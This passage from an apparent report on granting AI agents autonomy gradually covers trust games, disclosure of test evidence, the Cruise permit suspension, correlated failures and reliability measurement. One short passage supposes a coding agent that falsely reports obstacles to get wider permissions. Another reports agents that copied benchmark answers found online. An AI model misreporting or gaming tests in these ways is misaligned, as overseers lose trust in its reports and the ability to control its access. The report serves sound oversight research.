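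Hua and Watson's own model has an overseer on one side only. In each period, the overseer sets a level of access from 0 to 1. If the developer cooperates, both sides earn an amount equal to the level. If the developer betrays the overseer, it makes a one-off gain and the overseer takes a loss, both proportional to the level, and the relationship ends. The developer's type is its *temptation*, the number of periods of cooperative income that a betrayal is worth to it. If both sides discount the future at 10% a period, cooperating forever is worth ten periods' income. A developer with a temptation below 10 will therefore cooperate forever at a constant level, and one above 10 will betray the overseer sooner or later.

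The overseer can't raise the level too fast, because it wants the untrustworthy developers to misbehave early, while the level is low. If a developer with a temptation of 30 waits one more period, it earns one period's income, which is 3.3% of what it could grab, but the delay reduces the value of the grab by 10%. It will wait only if the level is rising by more than 6.7% a period. For a developer with a temptation of 12, the threshold is 1.7%. Doubling the level every period can be sensible when failures are honest mistakes, but it would give every untrustworthy developer a reason to behave well until the level stopped rising.

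#### What renegotiation does to the pace

If the overseer can commit to a plan, and its loss from a betrayal would be greater than any developer's gain, it wants all untrustworthy developers to betray it in the first period, when they have little access. To stop them from waiting, it has to raise access slowly for a long time afterwards. But a developer that cooperates in the first period has then proved that it is trustworthy, so the overseer will want to give it full access immediately. Untrustworthy developers who expect this will cooperate in the first period too.

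If the overseer would lose less from a betrayal than any untrustworthy developer would gain, it prefers the opposite plan, in which all untrustworthy developers cooperate until the level is close to its maximum. The overseer will then want to stall as the dangerous date approaches, by repeating the previous period.

Hua and Watson look for plans that the overseer would never want to change in either of these ways. The level in such a plan rises gradually, and the most tempted developers drop out first. As the periods get shorter, these plans all converge on a single path. The path starts at *q*^(1 + *rc*), where *q* is the share of trustworthy developers, *r* is the discount rate and *c* is the overseer's loss from a betrayal at full access, measured in periods of income. The next table applies this formula with a third of developers trustworthy and a discount rate of 10%.

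| Overseer's loss from a betrayal | Starting level | Value of the relationship to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

An overseer that could see who was trustworthy would get 3.3. One that starts small gets 90% of that if a betrayal loses it no more than one period's income, but almost nothing if the loss is 50 periods' income. Gradual access without commitment therefore works well against petty cheating but poorly against disasters. Access also starts lower when fewer developers are trustworthy. If they were a fifth of the total instead of a third, the starting level in the top row would fall from 30% to 17%.

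Raising the level to 100% can take a long time. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, the overseer loses 1 if betrayed, and untrustworthy developers' temptations to betray are spread evenly from just above 10 to 30. The level reaches 82% after about 25 periods but takes about 83 periods to reach 100%, because the overseer has to go very slowly to expose developers who are only just untrustworthy. The overseer might reasonably decide to tolerate those developers instead.

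All of this assumes that the overseer notices a betrayal immediately and that limited access offers only a small temptation. An agent that wanted something available only at full access, such as the key to a payment system, would have no reason to betray the overseer earlier.

#### Starting small in the laboratory

People seem to start small when they can. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had pairs of strangers play a two-round trust game with ten tokens to divide between the rounds. In each round, a player could keep that round's tokens or give the other player three times as many. Earlier research with the same game had found that pairs earned the most when about a third of the tokens were in the first round. In the new sessions, each player proposed a division, and the computer picked one of the two proposals. Players moved towards the most profitable division by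 themselves, and they cooperated more when a player had chosen it than when the computer had drawn it at random.

But nobody could change the stakes after the first round. This gave the players the commitment that Hua and Watson's overseer lacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would stick to a gradual plan once they had begun to trust each other.

#### When the agent can wait

The overseer may even be unable to start by granting only a little autonomy. *Full Discretion is Inevitable* studies a principal who lets an agent choose a project from a permitted list, when only the agent knows which projects are feasible. The agent can stay silent and wait for a longer list, and the principal can't commit to keeping the list short. If the agent is patient enough, the principal lets it choose freely.

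A coding agent could create similar pressure by reporting that it can't finish a job with the access it has, which the user can't easily check. If she usually responds by widening the permissions, an agent that prefers wide permissions has an incentive to keep reporting obstacles. To remove that incentive, she would need to be willing to leave some jobs undone.

### When evidence replaces a promise

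Up-front verification can sometimes remove the need for commitment altogether. Suppose some developers have test results that prove whether their agent is reliable, while others have no results. Developers can hide results but can't forge them. Of 100 agents:

| | Developer has results | Developer has no results |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 20 | 30 |
| Unreliable | 30 | 20 |

The 20 developers with good results show them and get autonomy. The 30 with bad results hide them, so 80 of the 100 developers show nothing. Only 30 of those 80 have reliable agents, or 38%, which is below the 56% that justifies autonomy, so the overseer doesn't grant it to them. The overseer gains 0.8 a task from each of the 20 agents with autonomy, or 0.16 a task averaged over all 100.

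The overseer would gain more if developers with bad results disclosed them. It could then grant autonomy to all 50 developers with no results, because 60% of them have reliable agents, which is enough to justify it. To get developers to disclose bad results, the overseer would have to promise them at least as much autonomy as it gives developers that show nothing. But it wants to see bad results only so that it can refuse autonomy to those agents. The best policy it could commit to is therefore the one it would follow without a commitment.

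Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, prove a general version of this result for one informed party, and Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with evidence*, extend it to several who may be competing for the same thing. Their main conditions are:

- The informed party can withhold evidence but not forge it, and can always show everything it has.
- Every type wants the same thing, such as more autonomy. Ben-Porath and colleagues also allow some types to want exactly the opposite.
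- The overseer decides only how large a reward to give. In Hart and colleagues' model, one reward is best for any mix of types, and the overseer does worse the further it moves from it. Ben-Porath and colleagues rule out side payments in their main example.
- If there are several informed parties, what one of them knows is not a clue to what the others know.

There may also be more than one equilibrium. Hart and colleagues select those in which people tell the whole truth whenever they have nothing to gain by hiding it. Ben-Porath and colleagues compare the best promise with the overseer's best equilibrium.

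The supervised track fails these conditions because it combines autonomy, penalties and payments, and the two types of developer value the combinations differently. Hart and colleagues give a simpler example of what goes wrong. A dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, which is 60 if he has no evidence and 30 if he has a rejection letter. The two cases are equally likely. If both types of professor want as much money as possible, the one with the letter hides it and the dean pays 45, whether or not she can make promises.

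Now suppose a professor with a rejection letter wants a salary of about 50, because higher pay brings duties he doesn't want. The dean can promise 70 to anyone without evidence and 30 to anyone who shows a rejection. Both salaries are 20 away from what the professor with the letter wants, so he may as well show it. The dean's average squared error falls from 225 to 50. But her promise requires her to pay 70 to somebody she knows is worth 60, which she wouldn't do without commitment.

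#### Checks that the overseer has to pay for

In these models the evidence already exists and costs nothing to show. Ben-Porath and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to an overseer that pays to check claims. For example, if random audits backed by a large fine have made every claim honest, each audit is a waste of money, so the overseer will be tempted to stop auditing, and developers will start lying again. The pre-deployment audit in the running example doesn't have this problem because half of the agents are unreliable, so the overseer wants the result for its own decision and will pay for the audit even if it hasn't promised to.

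Bergemann and colleagues cite both results but still assume commitment in their own model, where the designer also has to influence what an AI system does after it reports its type. Evidence about the system's abilities can't replace a promise about how the designer will reward its later actions.

An overseer can do better by requiring every developer to run the tests, because showing no results would then amount to admitting bad ones. All 50 developers with reliable agents would show their results, and the overseer would gain 0.4 per task instead of 0.16. Hart and colleagues describe older research that concluded that a seller ends up disclosing everything when everyone knows the seller is fully informed. They also argue that courts should be free to hold a defendant's silence against them. An overseer should likewise treat missing test results as a sign of bad results, especially when the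 tests are cheap.

### Cruise in California

The trial-and-withdrawal rule described earlier needs no commitment, as long as the regulator withdraws the product whenever the evidence becomes unfavorable. California has had to make such a withdrawal with driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Companies also need approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

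On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after one of Cruise's cars had collided with a fire engine, the department, a separate regulator, asked the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. According to the department's suspension order, the video Cruise showed it the next day ended at the first stop. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise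 could still test with a safety driver, so the department had in effect sent it back to the first stage.

Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video. A law firm the company hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had failed to point out the dragging.

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million. It paid $112,500 to the commission, and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. It also agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 and admitted to filing a false report. These fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Losing the permits was a far greater threat to the company.

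The department withdrew autonomy just 11 days after it received the full video. But this was a fairly easy case. The injury was severe, the department believed that the company had misled it, and few people depended on Cruise's cars. A hospital that had reorganised its staff around an AI agent would find it much harder to switch the agent off. The case also shows how much the record can depend on the developer. If no other agency had known about the dragging, the department might have kept Cruise at the highest stage for longer.

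California has since added milder penalties. Since July 2026, state law has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. In 2025 the department also proposed rules that would let it restrict a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation without suspending the whole permit. Threats of smaller penalties are more credible because a regulator can carry them out without shutting down a service that people want.

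### Customers and developers as overseers

Anyone who uses a coding agent is also an overseer. Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reported how people supervised Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

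This looks like graded deployment without formal rules. Users seem to switch from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. But people who had bad experiences may have quit well before their 750th session, so part of the increase could come from who remained. An interruption is also much milder than a demotion, since the agent usually keeps the same permissions afterwards. We can't tell from a rising average how many users go back to approving every action after a serious failure.

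A developer that oversees its own systems has to keep promises it makes to itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work to make AI more powerful. He presented this as an experiment.

Anthropic has given up something valuable, because a strong new model could speed up its research from the first day. But the company made the rule and would benefit from breaking it, and outsiders can't easily see what its researchers do with an unreleased model. The temptation will be greatest when a competitor is about to overtake it. Still, the promise is small enough to keep, which may be its main advantage. By keeping a 14-day promise in a way that others can check, a company could earn some trust for a more demanding one,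 just as a developer does by starting small.

Better records could show how reliably overseers keep their word. Each overseer would have to publish in advance which failures will lead it to reduce an agent's autonomy, then report every such failure and how it responded. Utah's pilot, for example, has conditions for moving to the next phase, and could also specify how many harmful errors would send the system back to the previous one. For coding agents, companies could compare users' permission settings in the weeks before and after an agent deleted something important. For Anthropic's waiting period, an outside auditor could check the access logs of each new model. If overseers usually followed their own rules even when doing so was against their interests, schemes that depend on promises would deserve more confidence. If they didn't, it would be safer to rely on evidence that developers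 must produce before deployment, and on limits that the overseer will still want to enforce later.

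## Does past performance predict later performance?

An overseer that keeps every promise can still promote the wrong agent, even if nobody has manipulated the record. The record covers tasks the agent has already done, mostly under supervision, whereas the overseer wants to know about later tasks without supervision. Getting from one to the other takes three assumptions, which people often make together:

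- *Fixed type*: the agent that does the later tasks is the same as the one that did the earlier ones.
- *Conditional independence*: for a given type of agent, success on one task doesn't change the odds of success on another.
- *Constant failure rate*: the agent fails as often when it works alone as when a human approves its actions.

Any one of these assumptions can be wrong while the others hold. For example, an agent that never changes may still fail in bursts whenever a database it relies on goes down. The schemes described so far depend on these assumptions to different degrees.

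| Result | Fixed type | Conditional independence | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 clean tasks give 95% confidence | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 30,000 clean tasks rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Entry fee for a 20-task trial | Needed | Needed to set the fee | Needed |
| Penalty for each failure | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The penalty doesn't depend on any of the three assumptions, because the developer pays for the failures that happen under autonomy, whatever their pattern. The developer only has to predict the average number of failures, although a burst of them is more likely to bankrupt it than the same number spread out. Tian's staged contract doesn't depend on the assumptions either, because it doesn't use failures.

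### What a small correlation costs

Suppose the outcomes of any two tasks have a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks, learning that it failed on one raises the chance that it failed on another from 10% to 14.5%. Even a correlation this small makes a long record much weaker evidence of the agent's reliability.

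If every pair of outcomes has correlation *ρ*, then *n* tasks provide as much information about the average failure rate as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent tasks. This number is the *effective sample size*. With 1,000 tasks and a correlation of 0.05, it is about 19.6. It can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 20 in this case, so another 9,000 tasks would add almost no information.

| Correlation between outcomes | Independent tasks that 1,000 tasks are worth |
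|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 |

In the running example, the best trial reviewed 100 tasks and allowed up to three failures. Suppose the agent's failure rate in a trial depends on conditions that all of its tasks share, such as the month's mix of customers. The rate still averages 10% for an unreliable agent and 1% for a reliable one, but it varies enough to produce a correlation of 0.05 between the outcomes of tasks in the same trial. Under a standard model (the beta-binomial), 19% of unreliable agents pass instead of 0.8%, because many of them take the trial under easy conditions, and 91% of reliable agents pass instead of 98%. If conditions after the trial are average, the trial's value over 1,000 tasks falls from about 350 to about 240. An entry fee also deters less, because developers profit from entering unreliable agents once the prize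 exceeds about five times the fee, instead of 125 times.

Agents' errors can be correlated because the agents are copies of one model. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent and the model misreads a certain kind of invoice, all of them will misread it. Shared tools have the same effect, since every agent that relies on an outdated price list will quote the wrong price. Agents can also influence one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many OpenAI agents coordinated through a shared message board.

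Repeated inputs are the easiest source to measure. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, and in a sample from FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. They calculated the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between questions rather than from the agent's inconsistency on the same question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES.

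When GPT-5 attempted GAIA's 26 hardest questions 64 times each, the intraclass correlation (the share of variation in results that comes from differences between questions) was 0.63, so the 1,664 runs gave only about as much information as 41 independent tasks. An overseer with a fixed number of runs should use them on new tasks before repeating old ones. In one example from Mustahsan and colleagues, 400 runs spread over 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs over ten. For the same reason, a trial should cover different weeks, customers and tools.

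### When one failure leads to another

One failure may also make others more likely. If a coding agent misreads a failing test and edits the wrong file, the results of that edit can mislead it further. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) describe such failures with a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. The failure rate is a baseline plus a contribution from each past failure, and each contribution fades with time. They distinguish *state incidents*, in which the agent gets a fact about the project wrong, from *action incidents*, in which it tries something invalid, and either kind can lead to the other.

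An overseer can learn little from a clean record about whether one failure tends to cause others. Suppose each failure causes half a further failure on average, so that each one that arises independently leads to two failures in total, counting itself (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). An unreliable agent that fails on 10% of tasks then has independent failures on only 5% of them. It has a 20% chance of completing 31 tasks in a row without failing, compared with 4% if all its failures were independent. If reliable agents' failures cause others at the same rate, the overseer needs 64 clean tasks instead of 31 to be 95% confident that an agent is reliable.

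Bursts of failures also complicate demotion. A second failure straight after the first may have been triggered by it, in which case it is weak evidence that the agent is unreliable. It is still strong evidence that the next few tasks are risky, which is a reason to take control for a while without demoting the agent permanently.

#### Evidence from logs

Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict later ones. They fitted models with and without a memory of past incidents to 163 sessions of coding agents, holding back 78 sessions that contained 52 incidents. They did the same for 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents face conflicting goals. In both datasets, the model with memory predicted the held-back incidents better, by a margin that was unlikely to be due to chance.

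The evidence is preliminary because the researchers chose the coding sessions selectively and regard their labels as provisional. Better prediction also doesn't prove contagion, since a difficult session will contain several failures even if none causes another. The models adjusted for some differences in context but could not capture everything that makes a session hard. This matters because clearing the agent's working notes might stop contagion but won't make a hard task easier.

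#### Taking control and giving it back

Yan and colleagues then simulated a project that switches between two modes. In one, a human directs the work and decides how carefully to check the AI's contributions. In the other, the AI works alone with minimal safeguards, which costs less to run. They assumed that careful checking makes past failures less likely to lead to further ones. The overseer's net benefit rises with the project's quality and falls with operating costs, checking, each handover and instability.

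A learning algorithm learned when to switch. It received the history of incidents as counters that rose by one after each incident and then decayed, some quickly and some slowly. In the table, higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Policy | Starting with the AI alone | Starting under human direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI always works alone | −98.1 | – |
| Human always directs | – | −96.0 |
| Learned policy without the counters | −95.0 | −97.2 |
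| Learned policy with the counters | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

The learned policy with counters beat both fixed policies. Without the counters, it did worse than constant human direction, so switching back and forth did not help by itself.

The successful policy has no fixed waiting period. It becomes more likely to hand control to the human after incidents. If no more occur while the human is in control, the counters decay, checking decreases, and the policy becomes more likely to return control to the agent. The project's quality may recover before the counters do, so a recent burst of incidents can justify more checking even when the work looks fine again. A much simpler version could use one counter that rises by one with each failure and halves every ten tasks. The human takes over when the counter exceeds 1.5 and hands back control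 when it falls to 0.5. A single failure doesn't trigger a takeover, but two in quick succession lead to one that lasts about 20 clean tasks.

The right amount of supervision depends heavily on the assumptions. When the simulation started with the AI alone, the human was in control 46% of the time under the standard settings, 1% when failures were half as contagious, and 74% when they were one and a half times as contagious. Raising the fixed cost of human operation from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the human's share of the time from 76% to 14%. The simulated overseer also notices every incident immediately, which a real one wouldn't. Yan and colleagues leave critical incidents to a separate emergency override.

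### Promotion should rest on uncorrected work

A supervised record can overstate an agent's reliability because careless reviewers miss failures or because careful ones fix them before anyone counts them. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time and a reviewer fixes 90% of those failures before they are counted. The delivered work then fails 1% of the time, the same rate as a reliable agent's work without a reviewer. If an overseer promotes the unreliable agent on this record and removes the reviewer, the failure rate rises to 10%.

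A reviewer's corrections can make an agent look more reliable than it is, which Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls *masking*. The success rate of the delivered work equals the agent's own success rate plus its failure rate times the share of failures the reviewer fixes. In one worked example, the agent succeeds at a rate of 0.667 and the reviewer fixes 70% of its failures, so the delivered rate is 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70, or 0.90, which is 35% higher than the agent's own rate. In simulations, an overseer that relied on the success rate after corrections granted 36% too much authority.

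The remedy is to record each output before and after review, and to base promotion on the version before review. Utah's prescription pilot can do this because the physicians' decisions are separate from the system's recommendations. It is harder with a coding agent whose user rewrites a few lines. Somebody has to take the time to judge the original version, and reviewers would have to log corrections that they now make without thinking.

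Even an accurate record of uncorrected work may be too favourable, because a reviewer also stops failures from spreading. Suppose an agent starts a failure on 3% of tasks, and each failure causes an average of 0.5 more unless a reviewer catches it. Under close supervision the failure rate stays at 3%, so autonomy appears to be worth 1 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.4 per task. Without supervision the rate rises to 6%, and autonomy loses 0.2 per task. An overseer that reduces checking in steps can watch for this rise before removing the reviewer altogether.

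#### How long an agent can run unreviewed

An agent's work may also get worse over time, for instance because customers start asking for things it wasn't built for. Azevedo derives how long an agent can run before its quality falls below an acceptable minimum. The average time is the gap between its starting quality and the minimum, divided by the rate of decline. In a reconstructed software workflow, the best achievable quality was 0.86, the workflow's complexity reduced that by 0.046, and the minimum was 0.75, which left a gap of 0.064. At a decline of 0.012 per period, the workflow could run for about 5.3 periods.

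In the running example, autonomy is worthwhile as long as the agent fails on fewer than 5% of tasks. If a reliable agent's failure rate starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point a month, the overseer has eight months before autonomy stops being worthwhile, or four if the rate rises twice as fast.

It should schedule the review earlier than that, because the formula gives an average and in many cases quality will fall below the minimum sooner. Azevedo's simulations confirmed that doubling the decline halves the time, but the formula overestimated the time by about 20%. Those simulations used the same basic assumptions as the theory, including agents that never respond strategically to the reviewer, so nobody knows how well the formula fits a real workplace. The formula also describes gradual decline, whereas a software update can change an agent overnight.

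### What repeated tests have found

The most thorough measurements come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Princeton University. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. (The original benchmark had 50 airline tasks, but 24 contained errors.) Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each instruction, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. In other tests, they changed the format of its data and made its tools fail at random.

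They score *outcome consistency* as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

| Measure in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
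| Share of normal success rate kept after rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Share of normal success rate kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Rewording requests generally lowered agents' success rates more than tool failures did. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their success rate when tools failed, but only two did so when the wording changed. An agent that built its record on carefully written requests may therefore succeed less often with requests from the public.

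Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They use "reliability" more broadly than this report does. Their overall score leaves out accuracy, so an agent that always fails the same tasks does well on consistency. An overseer can use that consistency to keep those tasks from the agent. But consistency also makes repeated runs less informative. If an agent always gives the same answer to a question, asking five times reveals no more than asking once.

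The tests have limits too. They included only 26 airline tasks, which is a small sample however many times each agent repeats them, and they used a single set of supporting software for each benchmark. Agents can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Princeton researchers found many cases in which an agent working on GAIA went straight to an online copy of the answers, and they have since blocked access to the common copies.

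### Updates that help on average

A new version of a model may do better overall but fail at things the old one did well. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small open models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each, before and after an update.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overall accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Questions answered reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
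| Questions answered reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Subject that lost ground | Physics | Law |

Chance could explain the number of worse answers from Qwen, so the evidence from Llama is stronger. The pattern matters more to an overseer than the averages do, because a law firm that had given an agent more autonomy based on its record with Qwen 2.5 might have upgraded to a better model and got worse legal answers.

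Nobody has found an easy way to predict which answers will get worse after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared several warning signs, such as low confidence and large changes in the probabilities a model gives to its words, and found that the best sign depended on the kind of task and on the update. This study too tested only small open models, since the method requires access to a model's inner workings.

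Asking an agent how it will behave doesn't help either. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same role description, memories and rules. All three models said they would follow the rules. The researchers then put them under pressure to break workplace rules in 12 regulated fields. Over 5,760 runs, replacing one model with another changed the agent's behaviour by more than the normal variation between runs in some cases but not all.

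The overseer may not know that anything has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots the same questions every day for a month. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor came out, and Claude Sonnet 5's answers changed on exactly the days when it reported a different knowledge cutoff date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also found dramatic changes in OpenAI's models between mid-August and early October, through the same interface. Political opinions and personal conversations differ greatly from office work, but an agent built on such a model would change when the model did.

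### Repairs and what they cost

An overseer can give recent tasks more weight by discounting older ones. For example, it could reduce the weight of every past task by 5% each time a new one arrives. The whole record then never counts for more than 20 tasks at full weight, and the overseer's confidence that the agent is reliable can't exceed 87%, even if the agent never fails. With a 1% discount, the record can count for up to 100 tasks, but the overseer takes longer to notice a change in the agent's reliability.

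Discounting old evidence does the most harm where failures are rare. If only the last 10,000 tasks are relevant, the overseer can't be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, so it can never justify autonomy that requires a rate of 1 in 10,000. Discounting can also make good agents look worse than they are. In Azevedo's model, the estimated success rate of an agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time settles at 75% if faded evidence is replaced by a neutral starting belief, and at 67% if it is replaced by an assumption of no ability. The overseer also discounts old failures, so a developer could wait for a bad record to fade.

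Resetting the record after each update keeps the overseer from relying on evidence about a different agent. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict version, in which the overseer suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and reinstates the agent only after it passes new checks. If every update leads to a 100-task trial, an agent updated every 1,000 tasks spends a tenth of its time under supervision, and one updated every 200 tasks spends half. Developers would then have a reason to delay updates, including those that fix dangerous faults.

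A full reset is also wasteful if most updates are harmless. If each update carries the 10% risk from the audit example, an overseer that was 95% confident in an agent should still be 86% confident after an update. It would need 13 clean tasks to return to 95%, compared with 31 after a full reset. But the overseer would need experience with many similar updates to estimate that 10% risk.

Re-testing can help the overseer decide how far to go. *RADE* (2026) suggests running each new version on a fixed set of old requests and a set of new ones, then counting how often the system's choice changes, for example from asking for approval to acting alone. The overseer can then look at the cases that changed. Some changes will be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated answers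 from the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. The count also misses answers that become wrong without changing the type of action, so somebody still has to grade the work. The overseer also has to either require developers to announce updates, so that it knows when to run the test, or repeat the test on a schedule.

Finally, the overseer can keep separate records for each kind of task, since agents differ across tasks. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* gives the same agent a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. But each record then grows more slowly. With ten kinds of task, the overseer needs 310 clean tasks instead of 31, or 300,000 instead of 30,000 where the stakes are high. More records also give an unreliable agent more chances to get lucky. If it is unreliable at all ten kinds, it still has about a one-in-three chance of completing 31 clean tasks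 in at least one of them. The overseer could let a good record on one kind of task count partly towards a similar kind, but it would have to guess how similar they are. Without that credit, an agent may never earn autonomy for tasks that come up only a few times a year, however good it is at them.

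## Do developers know how reliable their systems are?

The menus, fees and licences described earlier get developers to act on what they believe about their agents. But if a developer sincerely overestimates an agent's reliability, the overseer learns accurately what the developer believes and still promotes an unreliable agent.

In the running example, suppose half of the developers with unreliable agents mistakenly believe their agents are reliable. Of 100 developers, the 50 with reliable agents accept autonomy with a penalty for each failure, as before. Another 25 also accept because they expect one failure in 100 tasks, but they will get ten. Only two-thirds of the agents working alone are then reliable, and the overseer's gain per autonomous task falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If more than 80% of the developers with unreliable agents were this overconfident, the overseer would lose by making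 the offer.

A higher penalty deters developers that have doubts about their agents, but it won't deter a developer that is certain of its agent unless it is so high that it deters everyone. A developer that assigns probability *q* to its agent being reliable expects a failure rate of 0.10 − 0.09*q*, and accepts if the penalty multiplied by that rate is below 1.

| Penalty per failure | Confidence above which a developer accepts |
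|---|---|
| 11 | 10% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 50 | 89% |
| 90 | 99% |

A penalty of 11 worked as well as one of 20 when developers knew their agents' types, but when they are unsure, the lower penalty lets in developers who think their agents are probably unreliable. A penalty of 20 equals the overseer's loss from a failure, so the developer needs the same confidence to accept autonomy as the overseer needs to grant it. If the overseer keeps the money, the penalty also covers the damage from the developer's mistakes. It also gives an overconfident developer a reason to notice its error. If the developer starts out 95% sure that its agent is reliable and sees two failures in the first 20 tasks, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 51%, and it should give up autonomy voluntarily.

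The 20-task trial with an entry fee is less vulnerable to overconfidence, because the overseer sees results as well as choices. If the same 75 developers enter, about 41 reliable agents and three unreliable ones complete the trial without a failure, so 93% of the promoted agents are reliable. Overconfidence also makes the overseer's threat to refuse autonomy more credible, because a failure could now come from an unreliable agent and not just from bad luck. A single failure in the 20 tasks lowers the overseer's belief that the agent is reliable from 67% to 55%, just under the level that justifies autonomy.

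### Better knowledge or a different opinion

A developer may be more confident than the overseer because it has seen more evidence, or because it reads the same evidence more optimistically. In the running example, the developer has seen more evidence, whereas in Guerreiro and colleagues' model of trial and approval, the developer is only more optimistic.

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its agent is reliable and the overseer is 50% sure. If the developer's confidence comes from 10,000 internal tests, the overseer should want to know how confident the developer is, and a penalty is a good way to find out. But if both have seen the same tests, the developer's willingness to accept a penalty shows only that the developer is more optimistic. The overseer learns nothing new about the agent from it and should still require approval.

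A trial whose results both sides can see is useful in either case. After 31 clean tasks, the developer's confidence in the agent rises from 90% to 99% and the overseer's from 50% to 95%, so they agree on autonomy. But they disagree again if the agent then fails twice in a row, because the developer's confidence falls only to 63%, which is still enough for it to think autonomy worthwhile, while the overseer's falls to 16%. The two sides should therefore agree before the trial on which results will end it.

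If an overseer can't tell whether a developer's confidence comes from testing or mere optimism, it can ask for the evidence. Only a developer that has done the testing can show, for example, the results of 10,000 tests.

### Who should pay when only the developer sees the accuracy

A developer can also know something because it made the decision itself, such as how much to invest in its AI's accuracy. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, studies a developer that makes this investment privately. A professional, such as an engineer or a doctor, then uses the AI to decide whether to take an action that could harm other people.

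Accuracy here is the probability that the AI's recommendation rests on sound information. When it doesn't, the recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The professional knows the baseline accuracy that any developer can reach using public research, but can't see how much this developer has added to it. He can pay to check favourable recommendations, which exposes some of the unsound ones.

If the law makes the professional pay for any harm, he checks whenever checking is worthwhile and takes only worthwhile risks. But the developer doesn't improve accuracy beyond the baseline, because customers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see and the developer doesn't pay for the harm. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, though still less than is ideal. The professional then usually has less reason to check, but De Chiara and colleagues show that concern for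 his reputation can sometimes lead him to check too much or to avoid the AI altogether.

The next table uses the numbers from one of their examples. Going ahead is worth 4 to the professional but has a 30% chance of causing harm of 20 to others and 4 to his reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of unsound recommendations. The figures are the combined gain of the professional and the developer after they compensate any victims.

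| Baseline accuracy | Professional liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 70% | 1.74 | 1.78 |
| 90% | 2.36 | 2.60 |

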